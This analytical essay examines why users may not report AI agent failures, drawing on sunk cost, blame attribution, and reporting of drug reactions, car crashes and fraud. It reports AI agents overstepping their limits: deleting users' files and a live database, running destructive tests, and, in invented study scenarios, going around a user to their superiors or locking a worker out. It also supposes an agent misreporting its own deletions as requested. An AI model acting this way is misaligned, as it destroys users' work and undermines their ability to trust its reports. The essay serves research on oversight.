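In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 99.1 percent of respondents had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Of the 114 people to whom the question about AI costs applied, 64.9 percent thought the spending was worthwhile. They may have been making excuses for a product they had paid for.

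The first percentage is 115 of 116 respondents and the second is 74 of 114, so at least 73 of the 74 satisfied people had also accepted buggy code. Their two answers are consistent, because one question was whether something had ever gone wrong and the other was whether AI was worth its price overall. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and saves ten hours of work, and one bug takes three hours to fix. The developer still saves seven hours, and would be right to say both that the money was well spent and that the code was buggy.

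Nearly everyone had accepted a bug from an AI at least once. Programmers also find bugs in code they wrote themselves, so this answer doesn't separate loyal users from indifferent ones. How often it happened is more informative, and 78.5 percent said more than once or twice. People who read the code carefully reported it less often (a correlation of −0.53). Only a quarter of respondents read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8 percent read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, so many of them apparently knew the risk and had accepted it.

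Many respondents had also spent little or none of their own money. Employers covered the full cost for 34.5 percent of respondents, and personal spending was mostly between $1 and $20. Money already spent is therefore a weak explanation for the overall satisfaction, although some respondents may have spent a lot of time learning to use the tools.

The interviews contain a better example of sunk cost. Many AI services charge by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. One junior developer kept code he had doubts about because "if I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted", and planned to fix any bugs later. Keeping the code could have been reasonable if repairing it was cheaper than generating it again, but the reason he gave was the tokens he had already spent.

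Another developer also wanted to save money by not wasting tokens, but unlike the first, he considered future spending and didn't let past spending affect his decision. He fixed small problems in the code himself, because writing instructions for the AI would take just as long.

The junior developer's case also shows that people can accept bad work without persuading themselves that it is good. If the code failed later, he would have had good reason to recognise the problem, but he might not have thought it worth telling anyone because he had expected it. The interviews don't cover what he did next.

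### Staying is different from staying silent

All of this research measures what people kept using, spent more on or rated too highly, not whether they withheld a report. The theatregoers who used more of their tickets may still have complained about the plays. People who stay with an unreliable agent because switching would take too much money, time or effort may even complain more, as Hirschman expected of loyal customers.

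METR's follow-up is the only study here in which people withheld anything, and they withheld tasks, not failures. Many of them admitted it when METR asked. Users of agents might be equally frank if asked whether they had seen a failure they decided not to report, what they had spent on the agent by then, and why they decided not to report it.

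## Who gets the blame when an agent fails

A user might not report a failure because they think it was their own fault. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder of photographs, and it deletes the edited copies because they look like duplicates. If the user thinks "I should have explained what I meant by tidy", they'll write a better instruction next time and see nothing to report. If they think the agent should have asked before deleting anything, they have an agent failure to report, even though the same photographs were lost.

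Psychologists call the process of deciding what caused an event attribution. A user can blame an agent's failure on themselves, the agent, its developer or the circumstances, and the choice probably affects what they report:

| Target of blame | What the user might think | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "My instruction was vague" | No report, or a request for advice on writing instructions |
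| The agent | "It deleted files I never mentioned" | A bug report or a post about what the agent did |
| The developer | "Why can it delete things without asking?" | A complaint about the company, perhaps with little detail about the event |
| Circumstances | "My cloud storage must have failed to sync" | A report to some other company, or none |

The last column is an inference, because nobody seems to have tracked which kinds of blame lead to reports. People can blame more than one target, and someone who feels partly responsible may still think the agent behaved badly enough to post about it.

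### Taking the credit and blaming the machine

Attribution theory distinguishes internal causes, such as a person's ability or effort, from external ones, such as luck or faulty equipment. People often credit their successes to internal causes and blame their failures on external ones, a pattern called the self-serving bias. On its own, this bias would make users too quick to blame their agents, and the public record would contain too many failures that were really the users' mistakes.

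Research on simpler machines gives some support to this expectation. *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users* asked students about scenarios in which customers used self-service technology. The students saw the causes of good outcomes as more internal, stable and controllable than the causes of bad ones. Stability matters for reporting too, because a user who blames the agent but thinks the failure was a one-off has less reason to report it than one who expects it to happen again.

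Agents might attract more blame than simpler software because they do more on their own. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) found that the self-serving bias was more common when an agent had more autonomy, although the agents of 2004 did far less than today's. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe a similar result with robots. Participants blamed a robot presented as autonomous almost as much as they blamed the human involved, while they blamed one presented as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed the surroundings. But another experiment in the same review found that people held partners more responsible when the partners seemed to have less agency, so autonomy doesn't always attract blame.

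A direct test of the self-serving bias with a smartphone app didn't confirm it. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with an app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards the researchers told each student, regardless of performance, that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players. The assigned ranking had no statistically significant effect on how much students attributed the outcome to the app (p = 0.15) or to themselves (p = 0.06).

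Less sociable students took more responsibility for winning than for losing, as the theory predicts, but they attributed less intention to the app when they lost, which the theory doesn't predict. Among more sociable students, winning or losing mattered less or had the opposite effect. With 31 people, any of these patterns could be due to chance. The measures were also loose, because students rated how far the app had "deliberately acted in the given way", and a person can blame an app without thinking it did anything deliberately.

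### Accepting blame for what a computer did

The marketing researcher Youngme Moon showed in 2003 that the self-serving bias can weaken when people have a closer relationship with a computer. In her experiments, users who had disclosed personal matters to a computer were more willing to accept blame when something went wrong. This is relevant to people who confide in a chatbot and then ask it to do things for them. It may be less relevant to users whose agent knows personal matters only from reading their email, since they never chose to confide in it.

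*Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2021) tested a related idea with an imaginary virtual assistant called Q. Some participants read that Q was a partner that worked with them, and others that it was a servant that worked for them. All of them then imagined moving to a new town and asking Q to find them an apartment, which it did without further input. In one version, every apartment Q recommended was disappointing.

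Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am responsible for the outcome" from 1 to 7. After the failure, the average was 5.19 among those with a partner and 4.23, slightly above the middle of the scale, among those with a servant. The experiment had 239 participants, about half of whom read about a failure. A repeat with 201 people gave similar averages of 5.06 and 4.26. Since Q had done all the searching, this is fairly good evidence that people accept blame for failures they didn't cause.

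Huang attributes the difference to people seeing the partner as part of themselves. Participants indicated how much they did so by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. But this accounted for only about 0.17 of the 0.96-point difference in the first experiment. Another possible cause is that the word "partner" implies shared responsibility, as it does in business.

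Despite the extra self-blame, participants held Q about equally responsible for the failure whether it was a partner or a servant. If users of real agents did the same, someone who blamed their own prompt could still think the agent had failed and report it. Self-blame would keep a failure out of the record only if it replaced blame on the agent or made the user too embarrassed to post.

People who accepted more blame were less loyal, at least in their intentions. After a failure, participants with a partner were less willing to use Q again than those with a servant (4.46 against 5.16). In another experiment, in which Q booked a terrible restaurant for a friend's birthday, those with a partner were also less confident that they could use AI successfully (4.84 against 5.44), and this lower confidence seemed to explain their reluctance. A user like this might decide they are no good with agents,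 cancel the subscription and never report the failure.

These participants had known Q for a few minutes and had lost nothing, so the experiments are weak evidence about users who have been attached to an AI for a year. Such users may be much less willing to leave.

### Blaming the company and telling fewer people

Blame and reporting don't always go together. In another set of experiments, Huang and Matthew Philp asked people to imagine a disastrous holiday planned either by a human employee or by an AI that had learned from their travel history. Participants rated how likely they were to speak badly of the company and warn their friends against it. In the first version, with 123 people, the average rating was 5.41 out of 7 for the AI and 6.18 for the employee. Scenarios about a poor investment and a disappointing meal plan produced smaller differences in the same direction.

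A later experiment with 198 people repeated the holiday scenario and also measured blame. Participants blamed the company about equally for the AI's mistakes and the employee's (5.02 against 5.31, not a statistically significant difference). They were similarly dissatisfied in both cases, but again less willing to criticise the company when an AI had planned the trip (4.37 against 5.20).

Huang and Philp suspected that people felt connected to an AI that had learned from their own behaviour, and that criticising it felt like criticising themselves. To test this, they gave 205 people a holiday planned by an AI and varied whose data it had used:

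| After a failed holiday | AI used the participant's own data | AI used other customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to criticise the company | 4.32 | 5.21 |
| Blame placed on the company | 5.51 | 5.47 |
| Feeling of connection to the AI | 2.45 | 1.74 |

This evidence is among the most relevant to loyalty and reporting because it measures what people would tell others and shows a difference that blame can't explain. Many agents are personal in the same sense, since they read their users' files and record their preferences. If the result carries over, users of heavily customised agents would tell fewer people about a failure even when they knew who was at fault.

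But the connection was weak. The average was 2.45 out of 7, so most participants didn't feel the AI reflected who they were. A simpler explanation may be that participants were less willing to warn their friends because the warning would have been less useful. If an AI planned a bad holiday using my travel history, that doesn't tell my friends much about the holiday it would plan for them, whereas if it used everyone's data, they could expect one just as bad.

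That explanation applies less to an agent that deletes files, because the danger to other users doesn't depend much on whose preferences the agent has learned. Repeating the experiment with such an agent would therefore help show whether people were protecting themselves or judging how useful their warning would be.

### Developers who blame their prompts

Some developers blame themselves for problems with real AI tools. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people a programming task of up to 25 minutes in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* Most participants came from university software engineering courses, though three-quarters had done an internship or worked in the industry. Sixty-two used AI assistants of their choice, such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. Everyone then watched a recording of their own screen and labelled what they had been doing and feeling, and 14 gave interviews.

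Some interview participants blamed problems on unclear prompts or their own technical mistakes, even when the tool was at fault. One said that ChatGPT was always right and that "if the output is wrong, I must've messed up the prompt". Another ran into trouble with AI-generated code and spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken.

The researchers present both as examples of self-criticism, but the second person blamed the laptop. Blaming circumstances would keep a failure out of the record just as effectively as blaming oneself. It also makes the problem take longer to find, because the user looks in the wrong place.

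The first participant's attitude was almost the reverse of the self-serving bias. They had finished part of the task with ChatGPT's help but felt guilty about it and thought they hadn't learned anything. They credited the machine for the success and blamed themselves for failures. The researchers connect this with the impostor phenomenon, the belief that one's success comes from luck rather than competence. Someone who feels like an impostor might blame themselves whatever tool they used, so this kind of self-blame isn't necessarily a sign of loyalty.

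Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 blamed themselves, and others readily criticised the tool. One complained that ChatGPT had told them to "add the token" without saying where, and said a few screenshots would have saved ten minutes of guessing. Another double-checked whatever ChatGPT produced. The interviews show that developers sometimes take the blame for an AI's mistakes, but not that most do.

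Students may also be unusually ready to blame themselves, because they are used to exercises in which the mistakes are theirs. A chatbot's answer also depends heavily on the question, so users can easily believe that a better prompt would have produced better code. They would find it much harder to blame their prompt if an agent told to fix a heading deleted a database.

### What onlookers make of it

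Users who post about a failure also face other people's judgments about who is to blame. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who weren't AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In one, the AI bypassed the person who had asked for a military analysis and sent it to their superiors. In another, it locked a worker out of everything except work for 48 hours.

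In every scenario, some participants blamed the human in the conversation. They thought the person should have understood the AI's limits, walked away or switched to another model. Others blamed the programmer. Participants who knew more about AI often said the human had written a poor prompt, and one thought the person "did not give clear parameters".

Most participants still thought the AI had behaved badly in most of the scenarios. Twenty of the 28 said so about the military analysis and 21 about the locked computer. Most of the other seven in the locked computer scenario were unsure whether the worker or a manager had asked for the restriction. That matters, and readers can only guess at it when a report leaves out the user's instructions.

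The user got the least blame when the AI advised them to write a paper without logic or structure. Twenty-five participants called that bad behaviour, and many assumed the AI was broken or hacked. Participants were much more divided about an AI that revealed it had been using a user's entire chat history for profit, and five suggested the user should have known better.

The interviewees were onlookers judging fictional events, so their answers don't show how victims would divide the blame. A victim knows what they asked for and has to live with the loss. Banks also analysed the interviews alone and gives no count of those who blamed the human. But people who reply to a post about a deleted folder are onlookers too, and may well blame the human, like the Reddit users who told the owner of 48,000 deleted files that he had brought it on himself.

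Some of this blame comes from hindsight. Stedtler and Leventi explain that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame the victim. After an agent empties a folder, the instruction that led to it looks reckless, even if the same instruction had worked 50 times before. Users can judge their own instructions this way too.

Experienced and innovative users of a computing technology tend to be too optimistic about it. When they hear that it has failed, they are far more likely to blame other users, whereas later adopters are far more likely to blame the technology. If this holds for agents, the people who spend the most time in forums about an agent would also be the most inclined to tell a newcomer that the prompt was at fault.

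### Blame in public reports

When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, he emphasised the agent's behaviour in his posts. A defender of the agent could have asked why it had access to live data, but that question concerns Replit's design as much as Lemkin's choices. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the incident appeared on X first and forced Replit to update its agent. Publicly blaming the agent therefore led Replit to accept some responsibility too.

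Alexey Grigorev took much more of the blame when Claude Code destroyed his live website. He was at least partly right, given the mistake in his laptop's setup, though this could look like rationalization. He also published enough detail for readers to see that an agent had been able to erase a live database, which is useful to know whoever made the first mistake.

The Australian user who lost files to OpenAI's Codex app blamed the product, which was probably easier because they already knew of similar cases. The psychologist Harold Kelley argued that when people decide what caused an experience, they consider whether others have had it too. If everyone who uses a certain drill hurts their hand, the drill is probably dangerous, but if only one person does, they may have held it wrongly.

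Underreporting could therefore lead to more underreporting. A user whose agent deletes a folder may search for similar reports, find none, conclude that they did something wrong and not report it. The next user then finds nothing either. This would happen even without any loyalty to the agent, and a few early reports might be enough to stop it. No study seems to have tested this for agents, but researchers could do so fairly easily by showing some users similar cases before asking them who was at fault.

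The agent's account can also influence the user, because the agent is often the only witness. People prefer robots that blame themselves for a mistake over robots that blame the person or the team, according to research that Stedtler and Leventi cite. An agent's apology could make a user more forgiving, but it also gives them something to post, such as the screenshot in which GPT-5.6 Sol admitted running destructive tests on a live database. An agent that wrote "I removed the files as you asked" would shift blame towards the user, who might accept it.

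All three users reported what had happened, so their cases can show how people explain a failure but not why others keep quiet.

### When users are right to blame themselves

Sometimes the user is at fault. If a person tells an agent to delete the wrong folder and it does so, there is no agent failure to report. Leaving such cases out makes the record more accurate, and a campaign to make users blame their agents more would add complaints about agents that followed instructions.

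Evidence that loyal users blame themselves often is therefore not enough to show bias. They may use agents for harder work, or know enough to recognise their own mistakes. What matters is whether they blame themselves for failures that were the agent's fault. Suppose researchers gave people 20 failures, half caused by a bad instruction and half by the agent, and got these invented results:

| Average number of failures for which users blamed themselves | Indifferent users | Loyal users |
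|---|---|---|
| 10 caused by the instruction | 8 | 8 |
| 10 caused by the agent | 2 | 6 |

The loyal users would recognise their own mistakes as well as the indifferent users but would excuse the agent three times as often. If they instead recognised 10 of their own mistakes and excused the agent twice, they would still blame themselves more often overall than the indifferent users, but they would be more accurate.

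Real failures are harder to sort than this, because many need both a careless instruction and an agent that acts on it without asking. A clearer instruction than "tidy this folder" would have saved the photographs, but so would an agent that moved the duplicates to the bin, so that the user could restore them. If thousands of people write the same vague instruction, the developer has good reason to make the agent handle it safely, even if each of those people could have been more careful.

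A user can describe an incident without deciding who was at fault, and monitoring systems could ask for that description before asking about blame. The report might read: "I asked the agent to tidy a folder of 900 photographs. It deleted 212 files that it described as duplicates, including edited copies. I had turned off approval requests, and it didn't ask before deleting anything. I recovered 180 files from a backup." A user could write this whether they blame the agent or themselves. If they then add "I should have been clearer", readers learn what the user thinks went wrong and still know that the agent deleted 212 files.

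## What reporting on medicines, cars and consumer products shows

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects since the 1960s, so researchers have had decades to study how many reports are missing and why. Car regulators and consumer agencies keep similar records. In all these fields, people officially report only a small part of what goes wrong. It's much less clear whether loyalty contributes to this underreporting, partly because researchers have rarely studied it.

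### How many drug reactions go unreported

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended effect of a medicine. Regulators learn of many reactions through spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient chooses to tell them. As with an agent failure, somebody has to notice the problem, suspect the right cause and make the effort to report it. To find unreported reactions, researchers need another source of information, such as a team that checks every patient on a ward for several months.

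*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with this kind of intensive monitoring. The median rate of under-reporting was 94 percent, so people reported roughly one reaction in 17. In the middle half of the studies, the rate ranged from 82 to 98 percent, which means people reported between 2 and 18 percent of reactions. To estimate the true number of reactions, a regulator would have to multiply the reports by about 50 if people reported 2 percent of them, but by only about 6 if they reported 18 percent.

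Some of this underreporting is harmless, because a regulator learns little from another report of a well-known minor reaction such as a headache. But serious reactions often go unreported too. In general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95 percent even for the more serious ones. Both sets of figures come from a handful of studies, but another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, had a median of 85 percent.

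*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel off. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, but its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent of them, or about 27. At one Australian centre, 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Differences in hospitals' routines are a more likely explanation than loyalty to the drugs, because it's hard to believe that many Canadian doctors kept quiet out of loyalty to a drug that had done this to a patient.

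### Why clinicians and patients don't report

In 1976 the British doctor William Inman proposed a list of reasons why health professionals don't report drug reactions. He called them the "seven deadly sins", although later versions of the list have more than seven. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 papers using an extended version of the list. The table gives the main results, with invented quotations to illustrate each reason:

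| Reason | What a health professional might think | Share of papers that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I didn't know I should report this" | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | "I'll fill in the form later" | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | "A drug on the market must be safe" | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | "I'd look foolish if I were wrong" | 44.6% | 26.9% |
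| Insecurity | "I can't tell whether the drug did it" | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| Legal worries | "This could end in a lawsuit" | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | "One case won't make any difference" | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Fear | "This could hurt the patient or the company" | 10.8% | 24.5% |

Most of these reasons have nothing to do with loyalty. Someone who doesn't know where the form is, or never gets round to filling it in, wouldn't report a drug they hated either. Diffidence, or embarrassment, might stop an agent's user from posting about a failure where other people will mock their prompt.

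Fear comes closest to loyalty, because it includes worry about damaging the company that makes or sells the drug. But it also includes worry about harming the patient and breaching confidentiality, and only seven of the 65 papers found any of these worries. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* reports worry about the company separately. In that Ghanaian survey, 18 of 210 pharmacists (8.6 percent) thought that fear of a negative impact on the manufacturer contributed to under-reporting. Nearly three times as many mentioned bad publicity for their own pharmacy, and about two-thirds of those surveyed mentioned a lack of forms. The 18 may have been thinking of pharmacists who depend on a supplier's goodwill rather than pharmacists who are fond of the company.

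Complacency, the belief that regulators approve only safe drugs, is probably closer to ordinary trust than to loyalty. It would lead a doctor to under-report problems with every drug to about the same extent, whereas a loyal doctor would under-report a favourite drug's problems more than those of its competitors. The reviews don't compare doctors' reporting on the two.

Some versions of Inman's list also include guilt, which a doctor may feel after prescribing a drug that harmed a patient. An employee who persuaded a company to adopt an agent might also feel guilty when the agent fails.

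These surveys would probably miss loyalty that works through rationalization. If a doctor's faith in a drug led them to blame a patient's liver trouble on alcohol, they would say they hadn't reported it because they couldn't be sure of the cause, and a reviewer would classify that answer as insecurity. Some of the 34 percent who gave that reason might be loyal in this sense. But the cause of most symptoms really is difficult to identify, so the figure alone isn't evidence of loyalty.

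*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and found much the same as earlier research. All 44 studies found gaps in knowledge or training. Thirty found fear of blame or legal trouble, 21 found a lack of time, and 18 found a lack of feedback on earlier reports. Poor access to forms and software was a problem in 16 of 26 studies from low- and middle-income countries, but only 5 of 18 from high-income ones.

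Nearly all of this research concerns clinicians, who report what happened to somebody else. Patients are more like the users of agents, because they took the drug themselves and may have relied on it for years. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies of patients' reasons for not reporting. Ten identified ignorance as a reason, six complacency and six lethargy. Some patients hadn't reported a reaction because it had gone away or because they had expected it. Similarly, a user who has restored a file from a backup after an agent deleted it could easily see no need to report the deletion.

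The patient studies don't establish whether people protect a medicine they are grateful for by not reporting its side effects. Someone whose antidepressant ended two years of misery might well put up with nausea and not want a regulator to hear about it. A study could test this by asking patients how much they valued a drug, then checking which of their known side effects they had reported.

### How publicity and age change the number of reports

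Reports can also multiply when a drug hasn't changed at all. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 people who took the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the national monitoring centre before and after journalists took an interest:

| Period | Average reports per month |
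|---|---|
| Five months before any coverage | 6.00 |
| Three months with newspaper stories | 25.50 |
| Four months with television stories | 79.25 |

People had already been taking the new version for months when the television stories began, so the switch can't explain the jump in reports. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories had mentioned, rose from an average of 0.4 a month before the coverage to 24. One bulletin told viewers that more than 200 people had reported reactions, which probably prompted more reports. The numbers fell back once the coverage ended.

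MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect start to notice or feel it, or blame the drug for a symptom they would have had anyway. But publicity might also have prompted people to report reactions they had been having since the switch. Someone with constant headaches may not suspect a new pill until they hear that other people taking it have headaches too. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the monitoring data.

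A bigger surge followed a change to Levothyrox, a French thyroid medicine, in 2017. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, the manufacturer replaced an inactive ingredient, lactose, with mannitol and citric acid, and the new formula received widespread media coverage. French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, or 42 percent of all those collected that year. Researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation and didn't find one, though there may still be one.

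Like the complaints about GPT-5 after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, both surges concerned a replacement for something people were used to. Attachment to the old version could have contributed, but neither study measured it. People may simply pay closer attention to their bodies after a change they didn't ask for.

Most official warnings don't have this effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs about which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued an alert. For 43 of them, the researchers could compare reporting around the real alert with reporting around a sham date five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half for seven drugs in the six months after the real alert, and also for seven after the sham date.

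Most of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company whose business depended on the FDA's data, so they had an interest in showing that publicity didn't distort it. Their method could also miss an effect of publicity, because if an alert leads doctors to prescribe a drug less often, a steady number of reports could mean that each remaining patient has become more likely to report. Still, the results from New Zealand and the United States are compatible, because a notice on a regulator's website reaches far fewer people than the evening news.

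Reporting may also change as a product gets older. In the Weber effect, reports about a new drug peak at the end of its second year and then decline, possibly because doctors get used to the side effects and stop finding them worth reporting. *Diverging Safety Signals* looked for this pattern in three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and found it in only one, where the decline could have occurred because doctors were prescribing the drug less. A study of 62 drugs launched between 2006 and 2010, covered in Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*, concluded that the Weber effect wasn't real. A drop in reports about an ageing product is therefore weak evidence that people have become used to its faults.

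### Driver assistance: owners' complaints and crash reports

US car regulators receive both voluntary complaints from drivers and compulsory reports from manufacturers, and comparing the two can show how much a record depends on the owner. Most of the relevant cars have Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The best-known examples are Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious Full Self-Driving.

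The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its crash reporting order in 2021. Under the third amendment, in force since June 2025, the companies it names must report a crash if Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was struck. They must report even if they dispute what happened.

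The process still depends partly on the owner. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while others record or transmit very little. A company that makes the second kind may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and of the system's involvement only if the owner mentions it. An owner who thinks "I should have braked sooner" might not mention it. Loyalty could therefore keep a crash out of the federal data when the car has little telemetry, but would make hardly any difference when the car sends detailed crash data automatically.

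A company with better telemetry can look more dangerous because it knows about more of its crashes. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have sold or how far people drive them, so the public can't turn the number of reported crashes into a crash rate.

Owners' complaints cover events that the crash-reporting order misses. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The agency had 58 reports involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a story by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Some owners complained that the system had misread traffic lights or failed to stop fully at red ones, and that Tesla hadn't fixed or acknowledged the problem. If a car runs a red light and hits nothing, its manufacturer has no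 crash to report, so NHTSA depends on someone choosing to complain to learn about it.

So at least some owners do complain, even about a brand with famously devoted customers. But 58 reports from a fleet of 2.88 million cars don't show how many owners saw a similar error and said nothing. They also don't show whether those who complained were fans, disappointed former fans, or people who had simply bought a convenient electric car.

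In *Autonomous Driving in the Real World* (2016), Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns surveyed Tesla owners who used Autopilot and the parking feature Summon. Failures such as losing track of the lane were very common, but owners didn't consider them risky. The reason could be loyalty or practice at correcting the errors, as with the mild ratings that frequent users gave in Mittal and colleagues' survey of agents.

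Sina Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving for *(Mis-)use of Standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Participants said the system needed constant supervision and could do the wrong thing at the wrong moment. Some also admitted to hanging weights on the steering wheel to defeat the car's safety checks. Enthusiasts who had volunteered to test unfinished software were evidently willing to tell a researcher about its failures and their own misbehaviour, but they may not have told a regulator.

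Testers also had a reason other than loyalty to stay silent. In October 2021 NHTSA questioned Tesla about confidentiality agreements that allegedly discouraged participants in its early-access programme from sharing unfavourable information. A study that compared these testers' public complaints with those of ordinary drivers could have mistaken the effect of the agreements for loyalty.

Federal data can't show whether loyalty affects owners' complaints, because neither the complaints nor the crash reports measure what owners think of the company. NHTSA could partly fill this gap by matching the two sets of records. For crashes that a manufacturer detected through telemetry, the agency could check whether the owner had also complained, then survey a sample of those who had and those who hadn't about their attachment to the brand. Outsiders can't match the records reliably, because the public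 crash file omits the last six characters of each car's identification number.

NHTSA's reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent. In May 2026 the agency sought approval to reinstate the data collection for another three years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

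Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the extension but objects that companies can ask to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. The organisation had already complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, when NHTSA amended the order in 2025, that the new version did little about under-reporting by companies.

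In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) adds that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used federal filings to report three other deadly crashes and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. The driver's feelings about Tesla could hardly have kept the Katy crash quiet, because a fatal crash into a house brings police, an ambulance and reporters.

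### Fraud victims and online reviewers

Fraud victims are a useful comparison because they have little reason to be loyal to the people who cheated them. If they rarely complain to an authority, a lot of underreporting must have causes other than loyalty.

Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45 percent of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. They mostly went to a business involved in the transaction:

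| Whom the victims complained to | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment service | About 12% |
| A Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles complaints) | Just over 2% |
| Any government agency | Less than 3% |

Only 4.8 percent of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC estimates that about 40 million American adults were victims in 2017, so at that rate about two million of them would have complained to either.

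Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Sixty-one percent of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to someone, as did 58 percent of those who paid for a product that never came. Fewer than 20 percent of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained. Of the buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products who complained, less than 1 percent went to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

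Anderson doesn't explain these differences, but they may arise partly because some failures are clearer than others. A customer whose parcel never arrives knows who is at fault. Someone who hasn't lost weight can blame their own eating, and someone with a slow computer may not know whether the repair was genuine. Agent failures vary in the same way, since a missing folder is much easier to recognise than a badly researched report.

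Complaints can be informative even when few victims complain. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* used lists of victims and complainants from four law enforcement cases. There were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims, but areas with more victims had higher complaint rates. Complaints therefore gave some idea of where the fraud was, but were a very poor measure of its extent.

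The effort required to file a complaint also affects how many people file one. After the FTC redesigned its complaint website, completed complaints rose by 28 percent within a month, although the number of visitors did not. The old form had apparently kept people who had already decided to complain from finishing.

Online reviews have a different distortion. On many sites the ratings form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (Nan Hu, Jie Zhang and Paul Pavlou, 2009) gives two explanations. People tend to buy things they expect to like, which raises the ratings, and buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than those with strong ones. When the researchers asked everyone in an experiment to rate a product, moderate ratings were much more common.

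*The Polarity of Online Reviews* (2020), by Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl, examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and also concluded that this self-selection was an important cause of polarized ratings. The degree of polarization varied between platforms, though, and people who reviewed more often gave less extreme ratings, presumably because they didn't need a strong feeling to prompt them to write a review.

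The J shape can arise without any loyalty, though loyal customers may write many of the five-star reviews. A first-time buyer who loves a kettle can give it five stars, and three-star reviews can be missing without anyone having hidden a fault. Posts about agents could similarly describe disasters and triumphs but few mildly annoying sessions, whatever the users felt about the company. Reviews also rate a whole product, so a user who is happy with an agent overall might fairly give it five stars without mentioning the afternoon it ignored their instructions.

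### What carries over to AI agents

Judging by the older reporting systems, most agent failures would probably go unreported even if no user were loyal. The 94 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for agents, however, because it comes from a field with official forms, trained professionals and national monitoring centres, and it varied enormously even there. Agents have a weaker reporting system, but a user can post a screenshot faster than a doctor can fill in a form.

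Loyalty could still affect reports of agent failures, even though evidence is lacking that it does so in medicine. A hospital pharmacist handles thousands of drugs and has little reason to care about any particular one. Somebody who has spent months with one agent, given it a name and recommended it to friends has more reason to care about it. Patients and Tesla owners are more like these users, but the available studies of them don't relate loyalty to reporting.

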